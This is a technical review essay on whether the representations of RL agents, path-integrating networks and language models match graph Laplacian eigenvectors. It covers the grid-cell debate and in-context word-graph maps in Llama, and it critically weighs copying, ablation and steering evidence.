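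Rings are also an easy test, because any table of similarities that depends only on distance around a ring has the same eigenvectors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use this fact to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the interval between them, and they prove that word embeddings trained on such statistics follow sine and cosine waves. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words vary with the season. A match can therefore come from a symmetry in the data, without an agent or transitions between states.

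### The learning objective changes what an agent represents

Agents that solve the same maze can represent it differently. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared two standard algorithms in a maze with six binary choices on the way to the goal. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns the value of each action, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) mainly adjusts the policy directly. Both agents received images of the maze, used the same architecture up to the output layers, and learned to solve the task.

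The researchers looked for two kinds of similarity between states. Two states are symmetric if swapping them, and relabelling the actions to match, leaves all the transitions and rewards unchanged. Two states can also share the same best action. DQN's activity was similar for symmetric states, while PPO's activity was similar for states with the same best action. Symmetry does not explain the PPO result, since only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also symmetric.

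DQN and PPO also collect data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent, Deep SARSA(n), which learns values as DQN does but collects data as PPO does. It represented the maze as DQN did, which suggests that the difference comes from the learning objective. They found the same contrast between DQN and PPO in a pole-balancing task and the video game Pong, although the effect of symmetry was weaker there.

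They did not compare any of these agents with Laplacian eigenvectors, but their results suggest that a close match is unlikely. In an idealised version of the maze, the three smoothest non-constant eigenvectors separate the two halves of the tree and the two quarters within each half. In the half without the goal, the quarters are mirror images. Leaves in different quarters are ten junctions apart, but a network whose responses perfectly follow this symmetry responds to them identically, so it can't represent the eigenvector that separates the two quarters. A network that represents only the best action would represent even less of the layout.

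Neither loss seems to indicate poor understanding. Recognising that two wrong branches are interchangeable arguably shows a better grasp of the task than distinguishing them. It may also help in new tasks. DQN generally benefited more than PPO from earlier training on a different Atari game, though Halvagal and colleagues describe this as a correlation and averaged their results over only three runs.

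### Maps in navigation agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied agents that moved through simulated houses without vision. The agents received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, and training rewarded them for progress towards the goal. In houses they had never visited, they reached the goal in 95.1% of trials, at an average path efficiency of 62.9%, where 100% would mean always taking the shortest path.

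The researchers then trained a separate network, the decoder, to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory after each trip. They scored each plan from 0% to 100% by the overlap between its free space and the true free space. Plans drawn from trained agents' memories scored 32.5% on average, and plans drawn from the memories of an untrained network taken along the same routes scored 12.5%. The plans included some places the agent hadn't visited, although the decoder also relied on what it had learned about typical houses.

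The memories were also useful. A second agent that started with the first agent's final memory made the same trip with an efficiency of 85.0%. The increase from 62.9% overstates the memory's effect, because the second agent received its own training for this task. It was 13 percentage points more efficient than second agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained network. The memory helped equally on the return trip, which suggests that it contained more than a list of actions to repeat.

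This is strong evidence of a spatial memory, but the decoded map was metric, meaning it showed which coordinates were free and which were blocked, and the agents received their coordinates at every step. Wijmans and colleagues did not compare the memory with eigenvectors of a state graph. They also found no conclusive evidence of metric maps in agents with a depth camera, so an agent can navigate well without having a map that researchers can decode.

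*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used another loose measure, how much the activity of an agent's units varied locally across positions in a maze with a shortcut. The variance fell early in training, as the agents learned basic navigation, and levelled off before their more advanced strategies fully developed. This shows that stable responses to position emerged, but not that they resembled any particular eigenvector.

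Few studies appear to have directly compared the hidden states of an ordinary trained agent with exact Laplacian eigenvectors, and none of these agent studies did. Such comparisons are routine only for trained matches, like those of Gomez and colleagues. The closest equivalent for an emergent match is the Node2Vec result, which involves a two-layer model that takes no actions.

A successful agent's own policy may not give a usable state graph. Suppose an agent in the corridor of four cells always moves right and stays in cell 4 when it gets there. P then has only two independent eigenvectors, the constant one and (1, 0, 0, 0), and the second contains almost no information about the layout. The symmetrised Laplacian is undefined because its formula divides by the long-run share of time spent in each cell, which is zero for the first three. A researcher would have to use the state graph of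 some other policy, such as a random walk, and explain why the agent should represent moves it never makes.

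## Grid cells and the question of whether the pattern was built into the training target

The most heavily tested claim about an emergent spatial pattern concerns grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region closely connected to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires whenever the animal is near one of many points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. (Each point has six nearest neighbours, so researchers also call the pattern hexagonal.) An animal's grid cells form a handful of modules, each with its own lattice spacing. The thousands of cells in a module share the same spacing and orientation, but each cell's lattice is in a slightly different place.

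*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the strong evidence that animals use grid cells for path integration, which means tracking their position by adding up their movements.

### Grid cells as eigenvectors

*The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) proposed that place cells encode the successor representation and that grid cells correspond to its eigenvectors. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues note that, for a uniform random walk, these are also the Laplacian eigenvectors. If the proposal is right, a network that develops grid-like units without being trained on a spectral objective has an emergent match to those eigenvectors.

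The resemblance is loose, however. Dorrell and Whittington point out that many of the eigenvectors look like bands or shapeless blobs, especially in rooms that are not square, and that the theory gives each module only two cells. In a square room, for example, the eigenvectors are products of cosines, and swapping the two axes turns one eigenvector into another with the same eigenvalue. Sliding an eigenvector across the floor does not usually give another, because the walls determine where its peaks can be, so the theory lacks the shifted copies that make up a real module. Grid-like units in a network are therefore at best indirect evidence of a match to the Laplacian eigenvectors.

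### Networks trained to track their position

Three groups trained networks to path integrate. The networks received information about their movement at each step and had to output their current position, which the groups encoded differently.

*Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) trained a network to output x and y coordinates. Some of its 100 units developed lattices, which were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas. The lattices appeared only when the researchers added noise, set the speed to zero much of the time and penalised high firing rates. Real grid cells form triangular lattices even in square rooms, so these units may be closer to Laplacian eigenvectors, which also follow the shape of the room, than to grid cells.

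In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) used simulated place cells as the training target. Each output unit had to be most active at one location, with its activity falling off around it as a Gaussian. A layer with heavy dropout, which silences units at random during training, developed somewhat grid-like patterns. Sorscher and colleagues later argued that these patterns were no more hexagonal than smoothed noise.

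*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) also used simulated place cells, but gave each one an inhibitory surround. The target activity was high at the centre of the field and negative in a ring around it, the shape produced by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one. Networks whose firing rates could not go below zero developed clear hexagonal lattices.

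### The objection

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued that these lattices came from the researchers' choice of target rather than from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the optimiser, the position code and other settings. A network counted as tracking position if its error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a high grid score, a measure of hexagonal symmetry.

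Most networks tracked position, but few developed grids. The exact percentage means little because it depends on which settings were searched. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, so a broader search would probably have found a smaller share. The results for each type of target are more informative than the overall percentage.

| Target for the output units | Grids |
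|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | None |
| Polar coordinates | None |
| Gaussian bumps | None |
| Narrow bump minus wide bump, equal heights | None |
| The same, with heights that theory favours | 1 of 1,086 runs in the densest search |
| Difference of softmaxes | Yes, for some widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, with varied sizes and several fields per unit | None |

A difference of softmaxes also subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one, but each bump is first rescaled so that its values sum to 1 across the output units. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Sorscher's papers described bumps of equal height, while the code used softmaxes. The one successful run in 1,086 did not succeed again when they repeated it with two other random seeds.

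The last row matters most for biology, because real place cells differ in size and many have several fields. Networks trained on these more realistic targets tracked position just as well but did not form grids. Even where lattices appeared, the width of the target bumps determined their spacing, and almost every network had only one module.

The result for coordinates does not directly test Cueva and Wei's network, because the settings that Schaeffer and colleagues list do not include the injected noise or the firing-rate penalty that the network needed.

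### How a target can determine the pattern

The explanation involves the target's covariance. For each pair of positions, multiply each output unit's target activity at one position by its target activity at the other, and add up the products. Call the resulting table Σ, and let r be a hidden unit's activity across positions. Training on squared error then changes r at roughly the rate

Σr − λr,

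where λ is the strength of a penalty on activity. Schaeffer and colleagues take this approximation from Sorscher's theory. An eigenvector of Σ grows at a rate equal to its eigenvalue minus λ, so the one with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. The equation contains neither the agent's velocity nor its state graph.

A ring of twelve positions, with one output unit for each, shows how much the pattern depends on the target. For a simple bump, each unit's target is 2 at its own position, 1 at the two neighbouring positions and 0 elsewhere. For a bump with a surround, the target is 2 at the unit's own position, 1 at distance one, −1 at distances two and three, and 0 beyond.

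| Waves around the ring | Eigenvalue of L | Eigenvalue of Σ, simple bump | Eigenvalue of Σ, bump with surround |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.73 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions of Σ have the same eigenvectors as L, because the targets depend only on distance around the ring. With the simple bump, the smoothest pattern comes first, as it does for the Laplacian. With the surround, the two-wave pattern comes first, so hidden units would tend to fire at two places on opposite sides of the ring. The ring, the possible moves and the task of reporting position are the same in both cases.

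In a large room, the corresponding patterns are waves that run in every direction with one wavelength, and they tie for the largest eigenvalue. The requirement that firing rates not be negative breaks the tie. Three equal waves at 60° to each other add up to a triangular lattice with values between −1.5 and 3, while two waves at right angles give a square lattice with values between −2 and 2. Keeping the triangular lattice from going negative takes a smaller added constant, 1.5 instead of 2, and Dorrell and Whittington mention this kind of efficiency as one explanation for the hexagons.

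The equation also suggests why bumps of equal height fail. If the wide bump is twice as wide as the narrow one, it sums to four times as much over the floor. The target then sums to well below zero, and the constant pattern dominates. On the ring, lowering every target value by 1 raises the constant pattern's eigenvalue from 0 to 144 and leaves the others unchanged. With softmaxes, the two bumps have equal totals, so the target sums to zero.

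### The reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new results were entirely consistent with their theory. They argued that hexagonal grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should", and fail to emerge when it predicts they should not. On this view, the theory correctly predicted the failures with Gaussian targets, so those failures are not signs of fragility. Their longer account, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, adds that trained networks fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models do.

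Two more papers by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) rejected this defence. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* repeated that networks almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

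The disagreement is partly about reliability. Schaeffer and colleagues say the theory predicts lattices across a range of bump heights, but they found almost none in that range outside the softmax case. If the reply is completely right, though, and one can predict the lattices from the target's covariance and the ban on negative firing, then their appearance confirms a theory of training and adds little evidence about what path integration requires. Similarly, a match that follows from a theorem about temporal-difference learning adds little evidence about an agent.

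Dorrell and Whittington do not consider the need for precise settings a fatal problem, since the brain could use those settings. They consider the inhibitory surround more serious, because Gaussian bumps fit real place cells better. They also note that compressing the centre-surround targets without path integration already produces hexagonal lattices, but with orientations that fall into two groups 30° apart. Training on path integration as well aligns the lattices, as in a real module. The hexagons came from the target and the shared orientation from the task, so a claim of emergence can be true of only some features of a pattern.

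A good fit to brain recordings doesn't settle the dispute either. Networks trained on the softmax target predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex about as well as other mice's recordings did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published scores were higher for architectures with higher-dimensional activity, which gives a linear regression more patterns to combine. They call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, a good fit could partly reflect the number of dimensions, as a subspace match can when the subspace has too many.

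### Where the matter stood in 2026

Dorrell and Whittington see broad agreement that grid cells provide an accurate code for position that supports path integration under biological constraints, such as low and nonnegative firing rates. Several newer models produce lattices without place-cell targets, but many of them are trained with a loss that makes distances between activity patterns match short distances in space. Dorrell and Whittington show that this loss also favours a single wavelength, which depends on a length that the modellers choose. Removing the centre-surround target can therefore leave a preference for a single wavelength in another part of the loss.

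The cause of the hexagons is still unsettled. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Principle of Isomorphism* that path integration requires a module's joint activity to have the topology of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. When they built this topology into a network, hexagonal patterns appeared only if the torus had an intermediate size. They describe what selects the hexagons as an open problem.

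*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) removed position from the training target. Its network predicted its next sensory observation from noisy, partly masked observations and its own movement. Each of its 2,048 neurons could excite or inhibit others, but not both. After training, 58 neurons qualified as grid cells and 307 as place cells.

This is better evidence of emergence than lattices trained on centre-surround targets, but the grids were much less stable than the place cells. Across ten random seeds, the network averaged 30.0 grid-like units (standard deviation 19.2) and 299.4 place-like units (standard deviation 4.9). Letting neurons both excite and inhibit reduced the number of grid cells from 58 to 3, and letting the network learn a constant offset for each neuron reduced it to zero. Lowering the score required to count as a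 grid cell from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the number from 58 to 542.

A search over 1,000 combinations of noise, masking and decay rate used the lower threshold. Grid-like patterns were more common with more noise and did not appear with heavy masking. The search did not vary how similar observations at nearby positions were, although this similarity determines the target's covariance.

One of their tests bears on reachability. In a hairpin maze, the model's lattices broke up into separate patterns in each corridor, as they do in rodents. The researchers had adjusted the simulated observations to make their similarity follow the corridors, so the input already contained information about the walls. The model's apparent response to which moves are possible may therefore come from the input.

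### Checking whether a pattern emerged

A researcher can calculate the leading eigenvectors of the training target's covariance before training anything. If they already contain the pattern, finding it in the network is weak evidence of emergence. This also applies to matches with the Laplacian. In the ring example, the simple bump puts the eigenvectors in the same order as the Laplacian does, so a network trained to report its position through Gaussian place cells could match the smooth eigenvectors because of its output code alone.

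The next step is to change the training target while keeping the environment and the task the same. The target can encode the agent's position as coordinates, Gaussian bumps or centre-surround bumps. If the pattern changes with the encoding, it probably comes from the encoding; otherwise, it is more likely to come from the environment or the task.

Such a comparison is fair only if the researcher sets the criterion for a match in advance and reports every run. If a paper had shown only the best of the 1,086 runs, readers would have seen a convincing lattice without knowing that the same settings failed with two other seeds.

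## Whether a map that emerged is used or is a by-product

The path-finding models stored their maps in their weights, but a language model can form a map of a small graph while it processes a single prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers compared one such map with the Laplacian eigenvectors and found a close match. Others then explained the match as a side effect of copying, and later experiments partly restored the case that the model uses the map.

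### A grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid, wrote down the word at each step, and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 32 layers. They didn't tell the model about the grid. Its only task was to predict the next word, and they measured its accuracy as the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours on the grid.

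To look for a map, the researchers averaged the model's activity for each word over the last 50 positions. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the 16 averages vary most. Once the list was long enough, the words formed the grid when plotted on the first two components. Rings and honeycomb graphs gave similar results, as did other Llama and Gemma models. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the first two components still showed the ordinary weekly circle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

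The components' absolute cosine similarities with the two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors were 0.950 and 0.954 for the grid, 0.942 and 0.930 for the ring, and 0.745 and 0.755 for the honeycomb. A random zero-mean pattern on 16 words would score about 0.21. Llama was trained on ordinary text with no spectral objective, so the match is emergent, and it is better documented than most. However, these two eigenvectors share an eigenvalue on a square grid or a ring, so the score for a single component depends on which rotation of the pair one chooses.

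### The energy-minimisation account

Park and colleagues hypothesised that the model in effect minimises the Dirichlet energy of its word representations as the context grows. The energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model first learns the graph's structure and then uses it to make valid predictions.

A theorem connects this hypothesis to the eigenvectors. Let H be the table of word representations, with one row per word. It can be split into perpendicular patterns across the words, u₁, u₂ and so on, each with a strength σₖ (its singular value). The energy of H is then proportional to

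Σₖ σₖ² uₖᵀLuₖ.

Setting every strength σₖ to zero would minimise this, so the theorem requires each σₖ to be at least εₖ, with ε₁ > ε₂ > … > 0. At the minimum, each σₖ equals εₖ, which leaves the generalised graph drawing loss with weights cₖ = εₖ². The patterns are therefore the eigenvectors, ordered from smoothest to least smooth. PCA subtracts the average, which removes the constant eigenvector, so the first two principal components are the second and third eigenvectors.

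Researchers imposed the constraint that prevented collapse in graph drawing, but the lower limits in the language model are an assumption, and nobody has identified what would enforce them. The theorem describes what the representations would look like if the model minimised energy. It doesn't show that the model does so, because another process could produce the same components.

Park and colleagues also tested whether simple recall could explain the accuracy. Their baseline assumes that the model answers correctly if it has already seen the relevant word. For a graph of n words, the probability of this after l words is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ. For a ring of 50 words, the expected accuracy is therefore 64% after 50 words and 87% after 100. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly and then steeply, and a baseline requiring two sightings did not fit either. These results rule out perfect recall after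 one or two sightings, but not an imperfect copying mechanism.

### Copying the previous word

Arditi (2026) proposed such a mechanism in the ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. An induction circuit combines two kinds, previous-token heads and induction heads. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each position. Induction heads then find positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of the words there. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so this prediction is always valid and requires no map.

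Arditi ranked the heads by how strongly they showed each behaviour on repeated random text, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. Accuracy with all heads working was about 0.90, and switching off 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85. Without the top 32 induction heads it fell to about 0.40, but the words still formed a grid. Without the top 32 previous-token heads it fell to about 0.30, and the grid broke up. (Guessing at random among the 16 words would score 0.19.)

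The result for induction heads shows that an intact map is not enough for good predictions. The result for previous-token heads is harder to interpret because induction heads need the information they supply, so removing them damages both the copying circuit and the map. Either kind of damage could explain the lower accuracy.

### Why one round of averaging gives the smooth eigenvectors

Arditi also offered an explanation of the map itself. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one. If previous-token heads mix the previous word's vector into the current word's representation, averaging that representation over many occurrences gives roughly the word's own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi simulated this with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. PCA of the original vectors showed no structure, but after one round of mixing it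 showed a clear grid.

A short calculation, which is not in Arditi's article, explains why one round is enough. Let E be the table of random vectors, with one row per word and d columns. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. The table of their inner products, the Gram matrix EEᵀ, is therefore close to d times the identity matrix. Mixing replaces E with (I + P)E, whose Gram matrix is close to

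d(I + P)(I + P)ᵀ.

The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix after centring. If P is symmetric, they are also the eigenvectors of P and L, and each has a weight proportional to (1 + μ)², where μ is its eigenvalue for P. The weights for the four-cell corridor are as follows.

| Non-constant eigenvector | Eigenvalue of P | No mixing | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
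| (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653) | 0.707 | 1 | 2.91 | 8.49 |
| (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271) | −0.707 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The smoothest pattern's share of the variance rises from 33% to 73% after one round and 89% after two. The weights are exact when P is symmetric, apart from the randomness of the vectors. They are approximate for Arditi's grid, where words have between two and four neighbours. Adding bumps at the edges makes P symmetric. One round then gives each of the two smoothest non-constant patterns a weight of 3.44, compared with 2.91 for the next one, so a plot of the first two components shows the grid.

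The same calculation weakens the evidence for energy minimisation. In the corridor, one round of mixing halves the energy per unit of variance, from 2 to 1. We would therefore expect averaging to lower the Dirichlet energy whether or not the model is searching for the graph's structure. The match is largely predictable once we know that the input is a random walk and that the model mixes in previous words, much like the matches that follow from theorems about temporal-difference learning.

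Some of the model's activity supports this explanation. At positions where "math" followed "plane", for example, the activity tended to lie between the averages for the two words. But real heads transform the previous word's vector before adding it, and Arditi acknowledges that a single head cannot copy it unchanged. He also does not explain why the grid appears so late, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the list.

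Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a possible answer. They study attention heads that spread their attention over related words, such as a word's neighbours, roughly in proportion to how often those words have occurred. They prove that a word's representation then approaches a fixed vector, with an error at position k of at most a constant divided by √k. Further layers repeat the averaging and suppress the rough patterns. The map should therefore become clearer with more context and in later layers, as Park and colleagues observed. The theory assumes these attention patterns, and Yang and colleagues report that their assumptions account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

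### Interventions on the map

Later layers could use a map that formed as a by-product, so explaining how the map forms doesn't show whether the model uses it. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues had already changed the activity for the last word in the list so that its first two principal components matched those of a different word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, or 68% when they changed three components, compared with 17% without any change.

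These directions clearly affect the prediction, but that doesn't show their map-like arrangement matters. The same components also help distinguish the 16 words. Changing them may simply make the representation at that position resemble a different word's, so that the copying circuit retrieves that word's successors.

In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed the map's directions instead of changing them. He combined the top two components from ten runs with the same words in the same places, and kept a three-dimensional subspace that held 93.3% of their variation. Removing this subspace lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while accuracy was 89.7% after removing a random three-dimensional subspace.

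Ransome then removed the subspace while also switching off what he calls copy heads, which his accuracy figures suggest are Arditi's previous-token heads. With the top 32 switched off, accuracy was 28%, and removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, barely above chance. He concluded that the map is a significant part of how these heads contribute to the task, but not all of it.

His control is weaker than it looks, because a random three-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 0.1% of Llama's 4,096-dimensional activity. The top principal components contain far more of the differences between words, and removing that much from almost any relevant direction might reduce accuracy. The experiment also can't separate the map from the information used for copying. If previous-token heads create the map by mixing words together, the map's directions also contain information about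 which word came before, which induction heads need. The experiment does show that the removed directions matter and that most of the accuracy survives without them.

### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave the same model a mixture of walks from two graphs, a 4 × 4 grid and a ring of 16 words. In one version both graphs used the same words in different arrangements. When each graph supplied half of the walks, PCA recovered both layouts, in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that a copying circuit would have produced a single blended structure.

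However, averaging can also produce two separate maps. Suppose seven words form a ring, and a second ring links each word to the words two places away. If the previous word comes from each ring half the time, one round of mixing gives a weight of 1.44 to each of the two components that represent the first ring, 0.74 to each of the two that represent the second, and 0.19 to each of the remaining two. Both rings appear, in perpendicular subspaces, although the process only averages over neighbours. The energy measure doesn't clearly support the researchers' reading either. It should fall as a map forms, but for the ring it rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one, a change smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076.

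Their interventions provide stronger evidence. In the first, they took pairs of prompts that ended in the same word, one from the grid and one from the ring. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced its activity at the last position with the activity from the other prompt. They then measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other graph's neighbours, where 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete switch. The effect was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

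The near-complete switch at layer 30 is weak evidence about the mechanism, because by that point the model has done almost all its processing and the transplanted activity probably contains the finished prediction. The researchers also looked at neighbours whose connection to the final word never appeared in the receiving prompt. By layer 26 the model's predictions favoured these too, which they take as evidence that the model wasn't simply replaying transitions it had observed. But the transplanted activity came from a long walk on the other graph, where the model had probably seen those connections and could have copied them.

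In the second intervention, called steering, Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the model's activity over 1,000 grid contexts and 1,000 ring contexts and subtracted one average from the other. This avoids transplanting an answer from a particular prompt. Adding five times the difference to the activity in new ring prompts moved the model's preference 0.449 of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it by 0.019, and a vector from contexts with shuffled labels moved it by −0.006. The model therefore appears to have a general signal for which graph it is in, and this signal affects its predictions. The vector was much less effective at making the model favour particular connections missing from the prompt.

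Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying operates in parallel with inference of the graph's structure. The steering result is the best support for inference, but a signal that distinguishes a grid from a ring is not itself a map. The signal might also partly reflect how often each word occurs, since a walk on the grid visits central words more often and a walk on the ring visits all words equally. Kowalyshyn and colleagues leave a comparison with the Laplacian eigenvectors to future work.

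### Deployable and inert maps

Predicting the next step of a walk is a poor test of whether a model uses a map, because the model can succeed by copying. A better test requires the model to use the layout for something the walk did not demonstrate. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) designed such tests in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* and named the possible outcomes. A representation is deployable in a context if it causally affects the model's response there. It is inert if researchers can decode it but it does not affect the response. It is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it, such as a new task.

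They studied four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words each. Their first experiment changed only where the walk appeared in a conversation. In one condition, the walk was the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was part of the user's message, with several formatting tokens between it and the model's answer. The models reliably predicted a valid next word in the first condition but struggled in the second.

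The maps were about equally good in both conditions, and slightly better in the second, where the models did worse. Longer walks did not help. Arditi's account fits this result well. The prompt in the first condition ends with the current word, so an induction circuit can look up that word's successors, but the prompt in the second ends with formatting.

In the second experiment, the prompt contained a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it on the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. It could not copy the answer from the walk, because the words paired by the rule were never consecutive there. On the 4 × 4 grid, the models reached about 40% accuracy.

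The model may reach even this figure with little use of the map. The "two steps down" rule divides the 16 words into eight non-overlapping pairs. Six example pairs and the new word account for 13 words, so a model that only avoids repeating those words and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time.

When Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75% on the 4 × 4 grid, so an inability to learn the rule does not explain the failure. They also found that the map of the same words was less accurate in the examples than in the walk, so the models did not fully carry it over to the part of the prompt where they needed it. Lepori and colleagues concluded that the maps were largely inert.

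They also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Some did well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Because these models are closed, the researchers could not check whether they had formed internal maps, so their failures may be of a different kind.

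### Demonstrations from other worlds

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) found that worked demonstrations improve performance on the two-step task. Each demonstration contained a walk, examples of the rule and a correct answer, but arranged its words differently on the graph. The model could therefore learn what to do with a walk but not copy the layout. Lepori and colleagues had tried up to three demonstrations without success, but all of theirs used the same arrangement as the final question.

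With up to 32 demonstrations, accuracy rose for three Qwen3 models on all five graphs tested, and also for Llama, Gemma and Ministral models. It rose even when the demonstrations came from graphs of a different shape. Matsutani and colleagues measured the map in the final walk using its Dirichlet energy and a probe. The probe is a small trained decoder that projects the model's activity to two or four dimensions and uses the distances between words there to predict which are neighbours. Both measures stayed roughly constant as the number of demonstrations increased.

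Lepori and colleagues had found good maps alongside poor performance, and here performance improved although the map did not. A map's similarity to the Laplacian eigenvectors therefore cannot show whether a model will use the layout.

Demonstrations changed where the map was located in the model's activity. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations could not read the map in prompts without them, and the two maps occupied largely separate subspaces. Demonstrations also made the words in the final question's examples follow the layout more closely, and the model's attention shifted from those examples towards the walk. One would expect these changes if the model had begun to use the map.

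To test this directly, the researchers removed the map from the words in the final walk at every layer, retraining the probe and repeating the removal up to 20 times. They also removed an equally large component from random perpendicular directions, a fairer control than Ransome's. The table shows how much each removal lowered the log-probability of the correct answer on the 4 × 4 grid.

| Model | Map removed, no demonstrations | Random removal, no demonstrations | Map removed, 16 demonstrations | Random removal, 16 demonstrations |
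|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Matsutani and colleagues compared the gap between the two removals with and without demonstrations. The gap moved in the predicted direction in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the change was statistically significant in 12. They interpret this as greater, though still partial, use of the map.

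The result is less impressive in absolute terms. Demonstrations reduced the harm from random removal in all 15 combinations but increased the harm from removing the map in only eight, so much of the change in the gap comes from the model becoming more robust to random damage. Subtracting the random effect is reasonable, since demonstrations may protect the model against any kind of damage, but the conclusion depends heavily on that correction.

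Accuracy has a similar problem, because demonstrations can also teach a model to eliminate words that already appear in the examples. Matsutani and colleagues say that elimination accounts for a large part of the improvement. When they shuffled the final walk, which destroys the layout information, the Qwen3 models did nearly as well. Models also chose correctly among the three remaining words more often than the one time in three expected by chance, so elimination does not explain all of the improvement, but the smaller models' advantage over chance was modest.

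Three closed models gave clearer results. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy without written reasoning. Shuffling the walk lowered these models' accuracy much more, so they must have been using information about word order. However, the researchers could not examine the models' internal activity, so it is unknown whether that information took the form of a map resembling the eigenvectors.

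## What a match must be joined with to support a claim of understanding

To treat an emergent match as a sign of understanding is to rely on an argument of roughly this form:

1. The network's representation matches the Laplacian eigenvectors.
2. Nobody trained the network to match them.
3. The best explanation of the match is that the agent needed the environment's structure.
4. The agent has therefore grasped that structure.

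### The argument from emergence

The match itself is often uncertain, because most studies of trained agents used looser measures and because coordinates alone would produce a match in an open room. Studies can fix the first problem by comparing activity with the exact eigenvectors, as Park and colleagues did for Llama, and the second by using environments such as the U-shaped corridor.

Even if nobody trained the network to match the eigenvectors, the match can be weak evidence of understanding, because some losses lead to the eigenvectors without including them as targets. A match that is predictable from the loss shows neither that the agent understands its environment nor that it doesn't.

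The appeal to what the agent needed is the weakest step, because a match can be a by-product, as it is in temporal-difference learning without rewards. The best reply is that some tasks require the layout. In path-finding on the path-star graphs, for example, a by-product would not explain the models' success on arms they had not practised. However, this reply relies on what the models could do, which makes the match secondary evidence.

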